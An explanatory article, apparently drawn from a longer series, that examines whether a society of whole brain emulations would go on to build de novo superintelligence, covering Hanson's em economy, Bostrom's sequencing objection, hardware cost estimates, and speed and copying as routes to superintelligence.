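# Whether an emulation civilization would ever build de novo superintelligence

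## What is an emulation civilization, and why would a second transition follow it?

An emulation civilization is a hypothetical society in which computer copies of human minds do most of the work and make most of the decisions. Each copy would be a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain that is detailed enough to think, learn and behave as that person would. Nobody has yet built such a model of a human brain. Some writers on AI safety are interested in the idea because they expect the future to be safer if people build emulations before anyone builds a superhuman machine from scratch.

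The arrival of an emulation civilization is the first transition. According to a standard objection, the copied minds would then build machine superintelligence themselves, which would be the second transition. If this second transition is inevitable and as dangerous as building superintelligence directly, developing emulation first gains nothing and may add risks of its own.

### One engineer, copied and sped up

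An emulation is a mind created by scanning a person's brain and running the resulting model on a computer. If the model is good enough, an emulation of Ana, a bridge engineer, would remember her childhood, know her trade and worry about the same things she did. The economist Robin Hanson calls emulations "ems", and other writers call them "uploads".

A thousand computers can run a thousand copies of Ana from the same file. The copies start out identical and diverge as they have different experiences. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that act as one and whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group. Ana can also run faster than a living brain if the hardware allows. Subjective time is time as an emulation experiences it, so at 1,000 times human speed she would live 1,000 subjective years in one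 calendar year.

A thousand fast copies of Ana might finish a bridge design in a morning, but the design need not contain any idea that Ana couldn't have had herself. Superintelligence means a mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every field, including physics, law and persuasion. Ana might try to reach it by altering her own mind or the minds of her copies, which is called self-enhancement. This risks value drift, meaning that the altered Ana may come to care about things the original Ana would never have endorsed.

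Machines that don't emulate Ana's whole mind could also do her job. De novo AI is artificial intelligence that developers design or train from scratch, with no copy of a brain in it. Neuromorphic AI uses principles from the brain without copying a person. Its builders might study scans like Ana's, work out how the human visual system picks out a cracked girder, and use that principle in a new machine that has none of her memories. A partial emulation is a working model of some part or function of a brain, such as Ana's visual cortex, but not a whole mind.

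A good imitation of Ana would not be an emulation either. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use "emulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. They call a model that need only match the outputs a simulation. Their example is a language model that has learned from somebody's diary. It can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but the diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. If someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the language model will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it has none. Anyone who would trust Ana's emulation because they trusted Ana needs an actual emulation, since a model that only sounds like her may act quite differently in a situation she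 never wrote about.

### Scanning a brain and learning its rules

To emulate Ana, a team needs to know how her particular brain is wired: which neurons connect to which, through which synapses (the junctions between neurons), and how strongly. It also needs to know the rules by which neurons respond to their inputs and change over time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo posted in April under the name djbinder, calls the first job scanning and the second functionalization.

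Scanning a brain is a very large physical task, but researchers understand it fairly well. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion synapses, and telling single synapses apart takes a resolution of roughly 15 nanometres. No known instrument comes near that in a living brain, so a team would have to fix the tissue chemically, slice it, image it and use software to trace each neuron through the images, which destroys the brain. djbinder estimates that doing this with electron microscopes would take 30 to 40 million slices, about 190,000 years of microscope time and something like $100 billion. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue 16 to 24 times so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. If engineers can combine it with existing faster optics, the scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years and cost perhaps $4 billion.

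The rules are the less certain part. Researchers understand well how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds. Learning is harder to study because synapses change strength over minutes and hours, and the brain forms and prunes them over days and weeks. Researchers would have to watch a synapse change at high resolution in an intact brain, but the methods that reach this resolution destroy the tissue, so each synapse can be imaged only once. Most existing models leave out lasting change. An emulation of Ana built on such a model could react plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form new memories.

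Slightly wrong rules would not necessarily make Ana incoherent. The memo compares the likely result to long-term drug use, with Ana still recognisable but her learning, emotions and personality changed. This matters a good deal for the safety case, which depends on her character surviving the copying. However, djbinder judges that most differences between people lie in the wiring. If so, the field might have to learn the rules more or less only once, and could then scan one person after another.

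### Hanson's early emulation society

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the most detailed picture of an emulation civilization. Hanson assumes that emulations ("ems") arrive before de novo AI of similar ability, then applies ordinary economics to them. In his scenario, the population reaches billions and perhaps trillions, because adding a worker means copying a file and finding hardware to run it. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a living person, though speeds vary widely. Wages stay close to subsistence, which for an em is the cost of its hardware, energy and upkeep.

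Wages fall because emulations can be copied. Hanson had already set out this argument in a 1994 article, "If Uploads Come First", which is summarised in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong. Suppose Ana's work earns more than it costs to run her. Someone, perhaps Ana herself, can then profit by copying her, and the extra labour pushes the wage down. Copying continues until a copy earns only what it costs to run. Meanwhile, total wealth grows enormously, but people who live by selling their labour lose their jobs.

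Such a society would have strong reasons to keep working on AI. With wages this near to running costs, an employer who found a machine even slightly cheaper than an em would have good reason to switch. The society would also have the researchers to do the work. A laboratory staffed with ems at Hanson's typical speed does a thousand subjective years of work in one calendar year, so even a very hard research problem might not take long in calendar time. Anna Salamon, presenting joint work with Shulman in a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said emulation was "not a stable resting point" for this kind of society. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon nonetheless saw it as a place from which to build safe AI.

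### The sequencing argument and Bostrom's objection

The simplest form of the sequencing argument is that total risk is lower if emulations arrive before de novo superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines it in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's reading-group summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 27*, lists three benefits that emulations might have over AI, with a doubt about each. People understand how human minds perform, though they would know much less about modified ones. Emulations would inherit human values, but preserving someone's values may require a more faithful copy than producing a useful worker does, and humans are often not very nice. The change might also come more slowly and leave more time to respond, although it is not clear why it would.

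Bostrom objects that if brain emulation comes before AI, a transition to AI may still follow, and the world would then have to survive both. He gives reasons to expect this second transition to be easier to manage than a direct transition to AI. Even so, in Grace's summary, emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but its overall effect on risk is unclear once the second is included.

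A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if de novo superintelligence comes first, *e* the chance of catastrophe in the first transition to emulations, *s* the chance of catastrophe in the second transition if it takes place, and *p* the probability that it takes place at all. Emulation first is the safer order when

*e* + (1 − *e*) × *p* × *s* < *a*.

With invented figures of 20% for *a* and 5% for *e*, emulation first carries a total risk of 24% if the second transition is certain (*p* = 1) and exactly as dangerous as the direct route (*s* = 20%). That makes it the worse choice. It becomes the better choice if the ems can bring *s* below about 16%, or if *s* stays at 20% but *p* is below about 79%. A defender of the sequencing argument can therefore try to show that emulations would handle the second transition more safely, or that it might never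 come. Much of the older debate concerns *s*. The value of *p* has had less attention, and it is not obviously close to one.

### Where things stand in 2026

De novo AI is far ahead of brain emulation. Commercial language models already hold conversations and write software, and AI research and development draws hundreds of billions of dollars. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

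Their report, which appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in final form in January 2026, is the broadest recent survey of the field. It covers recording brain activity, mapping brain structure, and running the resulting model in a body. All three have advanced a good deal since 2008. The cost of reconstructing one neuron's wiring has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Recording lags behind. No method has captured the individual firings of even 90% of the neurons in a whole brain at once, in any animal. The team's summary of the final version, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, considers it plausible that researchers will overcome this limit in the next few years for animals with fewer than a million neurons. For mammals the gap is widening, because mapping large brains is becoming feasible faster than recording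 them.

The nearest thing to a human-scale emulation so far is a 2024 run at Fudan University in China, which Schons describes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). The Fudan team ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors for about five minutes of biological time, at 1/120 of real speed. The wiring was largely guesswork, extrapolated from an MRI scan of one team member's brain, and each neuron had about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. One of Hanson's typical ems would have the right wiring and run 120,000 times faster.

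Most of the news about brain emulation in 2026 has concerned flies. In March the company Eon Systems joined a model of the fruit fly's brain to a simulated body. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, reported 91% "behavior accuracy", which is the company's own figure. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the fly more modestly as a work in progress and a first step. In September Google Research and the Janelia research campus published the complete map of a male fly's central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) describes as the largest brain map to date.

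*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, October 2026) tests how much behaviour a wiring map can produce on its own. It models the wiring of one female fly as a network of 172,433 simple neurons. With nothing tuned to the task, the network steered a simulated body through nine arenas with 32 sources of odour behind walls. The simulated flies reached 95% of the sources. That figure fell to 18% when the researchers shuffled each neuron's partners but kept its number of connections, and to 2% when they replayed the same leg commands with the senses off. The particular wiring of a fly evidently accounts for a good deal of its behaviour.

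The wiring diagram does not account for all of the fly's behaviour. The team also tested 15 pathways whose role in the living animal is known, and only seven met the full criterion. In the simulated escape reflex, the signal stopped at the last link, which in a real fly is partly electrical and does not appear in the wiring diagram. A simulated odour activated 68% of the cells that store smell memories, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly, until the researchers reduced one class of connections to 15% of its strength. They could make that correction because decades of experiments on living flies had shown the correct level of activity. Nobody has comparable data for a human brain, which has about 500,000 times as many neurons.

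Some "digital brain" projects don't aim at emulation. In November, Stanford University announced a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people (The Transmitter, *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026). Such scans cannot resolve single neurons, so the model would be what Zanichelli and colleagues call a simulation.

### When a human emulation might arrive

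Schons, who led the State of Brain Emulation report, has estimated dates and costs for the next steps. Each step in the table below depends on the success of the one before it.

| Brain | Neurons | First convincing emulation | Cost | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | Under 1 million | In three to eight years | About $100 million | Not given |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten times the cost, ten more years |
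| Human | 86 billion | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

Schons calls these figures optimistic, and the margins would push the human date to the end of the century. Eon Systems is more hopeful about the mouse and plans to emulate its brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That would be quick, since nobody has yet mapped a mouse's full wiring. Schons also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. It would be a working human brain, but the sequencing argument needs a particular person whom others have grounds to trust, like Ana.

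Advanced AI could shorten the schedule, but only if it comes first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* accepts Schons's dates for a world without artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work in general about as well as people can. But its author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so the two timelines barely overlap. If AGI arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would still take about a year or more. AI could start tracing neurons and designing experiments immediately, but cultured neurons need months to mature and tissue needs weeks of chemical preparation. The work would also have to go largely in order, first finding the rules, then checking them on a mouse, then emulating a person. The author's very optimistic estimate is six months, assuming that everything works at the first attempt and someone spends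 around $10 billion. These are one person's rough estimates, made with the help of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, but emulation would still arrive well after AI even if Schons's central date were off by ten years.

### A conditional question

On present trends, emulations will not come first. For them to do so, something would have to hold back de novo AI for decades, which may now require a moratorium. Whether an emulation civilization would build de novo superintelligence is therefore a conditional question, which arises only if such a society exists before anyone has built a superintelligence.

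The second transition might not happen, or might take a different form, for any of three reasons. Emulations might remain so useful that nobody needs to replace them. They might enhance themselves to superintelligence, so that the first superintelligent minds descend from human beings. Or neuromorphic AI and partial emulations, which the same brain research would make possible, might take the place of AI built from scratch. An emulation civilization could also try to ban de novo superintelligence, but the ban would have to hold against ems who think a thousand times faster than the people who drafted it.

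## Could emulations stay useful enough that nobody needs to replace them?

An emulation civilization would have little commercial reason to build de novo AI if emulations remained the cheapest way to get intellectual work done. Robin Hanson expects them to stay competitive for a long time. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman argued that a society of emulations would move on to AI anyway.

### Salamon's argument that the society is unstable

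Salamon reasoned that if human researchers can design general AI, emulated researchers can design it faster. An emulation world would therefore eventually build AI unless something permanently stopped the work, an outcome she called "the stable cessation of research".

This argument would hold even if emulations were excellent workers. It requires only that AI is possible, that someone wants it, and that nobody prevents them from building it. Salamon gave the example of a clan of copies of a single person, who might want AI and could gain power through business or hacking, then use it to invent AI. Such a clan would want AI for its own purposes, regardless of how well emulations were doing in the labour market.

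Salamon did not estimate how long the emulation world would last. Hanson has tried to.

### Hanson's case for durability

In his post "Why Age of Em Will Happen", on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that asphalt now carries far more traffic than gravel, yet people still walk, wear wool and buy paper books long after alternatives arrived. He proposes that an old technology lasts longer when the new one's advantage varies greatly from use to use and when both categories contain many different designs. Intellectual work covers an enormous range of tasks, and both minds and programs vary widely, so Hanson expects software to take over from minds gradually.

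Living people are at a disadvantage when competing with software, because computer chips keep improving and brains do not. Emulation would remove that disadvantage. Ana, the bridge engineer from the earlier example, would run on the same chips as any program competing for her job, so a better chip would help both. Hanson even expects emulations to win back jobs that people had already lost to computers.

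He also thinks the brain's own "code" is unusually good. Programmers can quickly add another self-contained module, but the result is poorly organised, and each change makes the next one harder until someone rewrites the program from scratch. Evolution had very little spare room in the skull, so it had to keep finding more general uses for existing circuits, as Hanson argues in another Overcoming Bias post, *How Does Brain Code Differ?* This made the brain hard to take apart, but it is well integrated and its basic learning systems age slowly. An individual mind does lose flexibility after perhaps a century or two of subjective time, but an employer can start again from a younger copy.

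Hanson predicts a division of labour on this basis. Software would do narrow tasks that change quickly and depend on little else, while emulations would keep the broad tasks that affect many others. At Ana's firm, a program would calculate the load on each girder, and Ana would decide where the bridge should go and agree on the site with the client, the planners and the accountants.

In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) acknowledges that this arrangement might not last forever, because conventional machines would keep improving and might eventually outdo emulations at nearly every job. He considers this less certain than the displacement of living humans, because emulations have more ways to improve, but he calls it "a scenario worth considering". He expects later software to absorb parts of emulated brains, which would soften the change.

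### Ten doublings, or ten months

Hanson's estimate of how long emulations would have before they are replaced depends on how far off human-level AI is. He used to ask experienced AI researchers how much progress they had seen in their own subfield over 20 years. They typically answered that the subfield had come 5 to 10% of the way to human ability. At that pace, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years, whereas Hanson expects emulation within roughly a century.

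In Overcoming Bias' *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson converts these centuries of AI research into economic growth. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, so three centuries correspond to 20 doublings. If emulations arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain. Hanson expects an emulation economy to double every month, so these would take ten months. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through more than 800 years in that time, which is why he regards it as an era. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he says the era "may only last a year or two" in calendar time.

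Some of Hanson's critics think even ten months is far too long. They imagine a million emulated researchers, each 100 times as good as an average researcher today and a million times as fast. That is 100 billion times the effort of a thousand average researchers, so three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second. Hanson replies that a million emulations at that speed would cost at least as much as a trillion at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for them. He also says that most innovation does not come from formal research, and that where economists have measured the effect of adding researchers, progress seems closer to proportional to the square root of their number.

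The reply about cost is stronger than the one about diminishing returns. Under a square-root rule, 100 billion times the effort would still finish three centuries of work in about eight hours, and a thousandfold increase would finish it in under ten years. Salamon's argument requires only that there be no reason to stop research. Diminishing returns lengthen the emulation era, but they don't provide such a reason.

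### Hanson's premise and AI progress up to 2026

Hanson accepts that emulations could lose their jobs quickly if a single team found one or a few key insights and built a system that did almost everything better than anyone else. In "Why Age of Em Will Happen", he calls this scenario "pretty crazy" because past innovation in computer science has not come in such large lumps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said academic progress, measured by citations, is not lumpy in any field, and AI was probably at least a century away. Even when GPT-3 was making news, he guessed in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that emulations were a bit more likely than language models to reach human level first.

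His dates now look too late. Jason Furman used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had a staff of about 35, from recent graduates to senior academics. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what that staff did. This is one former manager's judgement, and many of his former colleagues disliked it. Still, it would be very strange for him to believe this if the technology had two centuries to go.

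The evidence on sudden displacement supports Hanson more. Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson sees no sign of economy-wide job destruction so far, although entry-level jobs will probably suffer. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, even if AI begins to improve itself. Progress has also been uneven. AI has made a breakthrough in mathematics but still struggles to run a business, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Furman's example also resembles the division of labour that Hanson predicted, with a few people left in charge of the broad questions.

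The assumption that rival software would be a varied collection of special tools has held up less well. One general method, training a large neural network on vast amounts of data, now produces systems that write essays, programs and proofs. Hanson's own rule is that new technologies with a simple common core are the kind that drive out older ones. His account of brain code has a similar weakness, since it compares brains mainly with programs that people write module by module, whereas the parts of a neural network form during training. Training has to fit everything the network learns into a fixed number of connections, much like the limit he credits for the brain's good organisation. Emulations may therefore have less of a lead in integrated, general thinking than he supposed.

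Hanson's estimate also shrinks if less AI research remains to be done. With the economy doubling every month, research that would take 15 years at today's pace would take one month. Suppose a moratorium stopped AI research five to ten years short of general AI, and an emulation economy then resumed it. By Hanson's method, the work would take 10 to 20 days, or 27 to 55 subjective years at 1,000 times human speed, so Ana might see the whole era within one career.

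### What it would cost to run Ana

These timetables assume that emulations are cheap and fast. djbinder's memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates how much present-day hardware one would need, measured in H100s, the graphics processors that Nvidia sells to AI data centres.

The memo begins with a moderately detailed model that divides each neuron into five electrical compartments. A computer updates every neuron and synapse 10,000 times per second of brain time. At human speed this takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98% of them for synapses. An H100 can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ of these operations a second, because it can't use its fastest circuits, which handle only dense matrix arithmetic. The arithmetic alone would need about 200,000 H100s. Moving the data in and out of memory is slower than the arithmetic and raises the number to between 400,000 and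 a million.

Most of this computation is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of the updates happen when no signal has arrived. Updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it makes the whole simulation 10 to 50 times more efficient, and less precise arithmetic saves another factor of two. Adding long-term learning, which the starting model leaves out, roughly doubles the work, but the savings are much larger. With these changes, the arithmetic needs only about 5,000 chips.

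Memory then becomes the limit. The computer has to store the state of every synapse, active or not, which takes about 3.5 petabytes with learning included. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the data fill about 40,000 chips. djbinder's lower estimates assume that engineers can delete the weakest synapses without doing harm. The costs below assume a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Estimate | Weak synapses deleted | Data to hold | H100-class chips | Cost per hour |
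|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | None | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Central | A moderate share | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Low | Most | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

Nobody has validated these deletions in a detailed brain simulation, so the central estimate of $40,000 an hour depends on a guess that Ana would still be Ana without many of her weaker connections. If the guess is wrong, the high estimate applies.

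Memory also limits the largest brain simulations in practice. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) reports a run with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The program saved memory partly by recomputing synapses when it needed them instead of storing them. This works when a formula generates the wiring, because running the formula again gives the same result. No formula will regenerate the connections that Ana acquired by growing up and learning engineering, so an emulation of her has to store them.

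### Five times human speed, or a thousand

On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson explained why his typical emulation runs at 1,000 times human speed. A brain is a highly parallel process, so an owner can speed up an emulation by giving it more processors. He chose 1,000 because it fits a subjective century, about one career, into the month that the economy takes to double. He offered no hardware measurements to support the figure.

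djbinder's ceiling is about five times human speed. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, or 100 microseconds. To run at five times human speed, the computer must finish each step in 20 microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each chip looks after 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them, which leaves nine for everything else. At ten times human speed the whole step may last only ten microseconds, less than the neurons alone require. At 1,000 times the limit is a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels about 30 metres. On LineShine, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop through the network.

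Even small neural circuits are hard to simulate faster by adding processors. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a patch of cortex with about 77,000 simple neurons on four processors. The simulation ran at 22.7 times biological speed, a record for this standard test. With eight processors, it ran at 15.6 times at most. Updating the neurons took the smallest share of the time, and most of the rest was spent moving signals around. Researchers in the field hope to reach 100 times biological speed. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as this patch.

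However, the limit of five depends on djbinder's assumption that all the chips must synchronise before each new step. Signals in a brain take time to arrive, and in Feng and colleagues' simulation the average message was not due for about 76 steps. Their software uses this time to send messages while the chips are computing. An owner could also buy more chips and give each one fewer neurons, at a higher price per emulation. Future hardware may be far better suited to the task. Even so, Hanson's figure is 200 times the memo's ceiling, and no existing machine comes close to that figure for a whole human brain.

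### Against human wages and AI

A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. Running Ana's emulation for an hour costs $40,000 at the central estimate and yields one to five hours of her work, depending on how fast the emulation runs. Each hour of work therefore costs $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times as much as hiring the living Ana.

AI models are much cheaper to run than emulations. By the memo's estimate, the 20,000 chips that run one emulation could serve 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once, or about 200 if future models need 100 chips each. At the model prices djbinder uses, an AI model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents. An emulation would spend several hours on it at $40,000 an hour, which is roughly a million times as expensive. This comparison favors the AI model, because the two documents may differ in quality and the AI model's price covers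 only the final text. But even if the ratio is a hundred times too high, the emulation would still cost about 10,000 times as much.

On these figures, an emulation civilization could not exist. djbinder estimates that the world's AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Together, those chips could run about 2,000 emulations. A billion emulations at human speed would need 500,000 times as many chips.

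An emulation civilization therefore requires a huge fall in costs. If chips become 200 times cheaper, Ana's emulation can match the living Ana's wage even at human speed. But AI runs on the same chips and becomes cheaper too, so her position against AI improves only if running a brain takes less computation. A moratorium might not remove this competition either, because it could halt the development of better models but leave existing ones in use, and those would already be cheaper than emulations at many tasks.

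High costs also weaken part of Salamon's argument, because the rapid second transition requires the same cheap, fast emulations as Hanson's economy. A few thousand emulations running at close to human speed would add little to the world's supply of researchers and might bring general AI forward only slightly.

### The most uncertain figures

The largest uncertainty is how much biological detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues call hardware requirements "radically uncertain" for this reason. They cite a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom whose estimates for a human brain range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. The memo's range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips looks narrow only because the memo assumes one level of detail.

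The comparison with wages would not hold at either end of the wider range. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, one high-end graphics processor from 2023 might be enough, according to *How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps*. If the processor cost $2 an hour, Ana's emulation would cost a hundredth of a professional's wage. At 10³⁰ operations a second, it would need about 15 quadrillion H100s, and nobody would ever run one on this kind of hardware.

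Other inputs matter less but are also uncertain. The saving from updating only active synapses depends on how often neurons fire across the whole brain and on how well tens of thousands of chips can exchange signals. No published test covers a network of that size. djbinder also states that the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed hardware calculations. The figures are a useful worked example of what drives the cost, but they are not enough on their own to establish whether emulations could ever earn enough to cover their cost.

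### A cheaper copy through distillation

Distillation, which means training a small neural network to reproduce what a larger system does, could reduce the computation needed much further. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith's widely used estimate is that about 10¹⁵ operations a second may be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. That is 300 to 1,000 times less than the memo's streamlined emulation uses.

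How well it works would depend on the small network's training data. If engineers can divide the brain into regions and train a replacement for each one on the signals that pass through it, they will have a great deal of data, and the training could take fairly little compute. If they can use only what Ana says and does, each hour of her life provides very little data.

Her behaviour over the next few seconds is probably easy to copy, but the way her beliefs and loyalties would change over several years is much harder, because the engineers may have to run the full emulation through those years. At the central estimate, one subjective year costs about $350 million at human speed, or $70 million at five times human speed. It also requires a person to live through that year to produce training data.

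Distillation creates another problem for the sequencing argument. A network that learned only from Ana's behaviour would be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, so it might do her job very well without deserving the trust people placed in her. Replacing the brain region by region might preserve more of her, but nobody knows how much.

djbinder doubts that even a distilled emulation would compete with purpose-built AI. The brain evolved under tight physical limits and spends much of its effort on things that have nothing to do with abstract thought. A faithful copy inherits that burden, and an AI developer can leave it out.

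### Keeping a job is not the same as having no superior

Even if all these estimates are too pessimistic and emulations keep their jobs, someone could still build a mind superior to theirs. Workers can stay employed alongside machines that are better than they are at everything. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, expects many jobs to still require humans after general AI arrives, partly because of comparative advantage.

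Comparative advantage concerns what a worker gives up by doing one task instead of another. Imagine a superintelligent machine that can produce 100 bridge designs or 1,000 inspection reports in an hour. In the same time, Ana can produce one design or 20 reports. Writing 20 reports means two fewer designs from the machine, but only one fewer from Ana. If the machine's owner pays her the value of one and a half designs for 20 reports, both of them gain, and Ana has a job even though a superintelligence exists.

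This protects a living person better than it protects an emulation. An owner can run the machine's software on the chips that hold Ana's emulation, but not on the living Ana's brain. If the machine needs no more hardware than she does, replacing her with a second copy of the machine raises output on those chips from 20 reports an hour to 1,000. Emulated Ana is safe only in work where she produces more per chip than any available program, or where customers insist on a human mind. Hanson counts shared hardware in favour of emulations, but it also makes them easier to replace.

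Hanson makes a modest claim about income. In "Why Age of Em Will Happen" he writes that his scenario would remain relevant even if emulations collected only 10% of world income soon after they appeared. The other 90% could go to owners of land and machines, including machines far more intelligent than any emulation. People still walk to the shops, as he observes, and this did not stop anyone from building aircraft. Nor would emulations losing every job show that superintelligence had been built, since a large set of narrow programs could take those jobs.

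The danger in the second transition comes from the existence of a superintelligence, and a single laboratory could build one. A healthy market for emulated labour would weaken one motive for doing so, because fewer employers would want a replacement, but governments, ambitious clans and curious scientists would still have other motives. If all of them together had only a 1% chance of succeeding in any subjective year, then at 1,000 times human speed the chance of getting through a single calendar year without superintelligence would be about one in 23,000. At five times human speed, it would take two centuries to reach the same odds. Slower emulations would delay a second transition, but its probability stays well below one only if the yearly chance falls almost to zero and remains there, which is Salamon's stable end to research.

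## Could emulations make themselves superintelligent?

An emulation civilization might reach superintelligence without inventing a new kind of machine. Ana's employer could speed up and copy her emulation, and could also edit it or connect it to someone else's.

Emulation alone probably doesn't lead to superintelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers calls a method of making minds "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent minds. Machine learning probably qualifies, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Human reproduction doesn't, because people can't have more intelligent children by getting better at conceiving them. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) puts brain emulation closer to reproduction. A better scan makes the emulation more like Ana, the person scanned, and once it matches her, further accuracy adds nothing. To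 get past the human level, the emulation's makers need to add some other method.

Emulations could use several methods, which lead to different kinds of superintelligence. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three kinds. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large group of lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and vastly better. Chalmers counts only better thinking, not faster thinking, as greater intelligence.

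### Running faster

Speeding Ana up requires no knowledge of her brain beyond what the emulation already contains. Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a mind running even 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them every year.

More hardware produces more speed only if the work divides well. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a standard rule in computing. If *n* processors can share a fraction *f* of a program's work, and a single processor has to do the rest one step at a time, the program runs

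1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

times as fast as it would on one processor. Treat the whole machine that runs Ana at human speed as one processor. If further machines can share 99% of its work, a thousand of them make her 91 times as fast, and no number of machines can make her more than 100 times as fast. Reaching Hanson's typical speed of 1,000 in this way requires more than 99.9% of the work to be divisible.

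Emulated engineers could also design faster computers and then move onto them. Chalmers traces this "speed explosion" to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who described it in 1985. If the engineers double the speed of computers every two subjective years, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. Physics rules out infinite speed, and manufacturing would probably slow the process much earlier, because a chip factory does not automatically speed up when the engineers do.

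A fast Ana would be formidable in any contest that depended on quick decisions. But if she couldn't solve a problem in a long human life, she may well fail to solve it at 1,000 times the speed too. Within a few calendar months, she would also reach the age at which Hanson expects minds to lose their flexibility.

### Running many copies

Copying Ana requires no further knowledge of her brain either. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed over a very wide range of speeds. If so, an employer could run one Ana at 1,000 times human speed or 1,000 Anas at human speed for about the same cost. The fast Ana is better for work in which every step depends on the last, while the copies are better for work that splits into separate parts, such as inspecting every bridge in a country.

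Copying could also feed on itself if the copies worked on emulation software. Shulman described how in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a 2008 post on Overcoming Bias. Let *s* be the research done so far, in researcher-years, and *h* the amount of hardware. Let *e* be the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises as the software improves. The rate of research is then

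d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*).

If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, research grows exponentially. If it doubles every year, then with ten times the hardware it would double about every five weeks. Each doubling takes longer than the one before if *e* rises more slowly than *s*, and less time if *e* rises faster.

Shulman thought a government could give such a project enough of the country's server farms to run many millions of copies, and that explosive progress would follow. The hardware estimates discussed earlier allow only about 2,000 emulations on all the AI chips in the world. Shulman's own model predicts much less progress with so few emulations, because each software improvement adds few researchers and diminishing returns may cancel out the gain. The post also quotes Hanson, who expected engineers to find the first large savings easily and later ones with difficulty. In that case *e*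 would rise steeply and then level off.

This cycle makes emulations cheaper and more numerous. It could produce a collective superintelligence, but no individual emulation would be smarter than the person it was copied from.

### Organising copies of tested minds

The same hardware would yield more if the copies were always at their best. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) says this is possible because copies are willing to be deleted. Ana's employer saves her state regularly and finds the moment when she was most productive, perhaps after a good night's sleep. For each short job, the employer starts a copy from that moment and deletes it when the job is done. Shulman suggests this might multiply output severalfold for jobs of under an hour.

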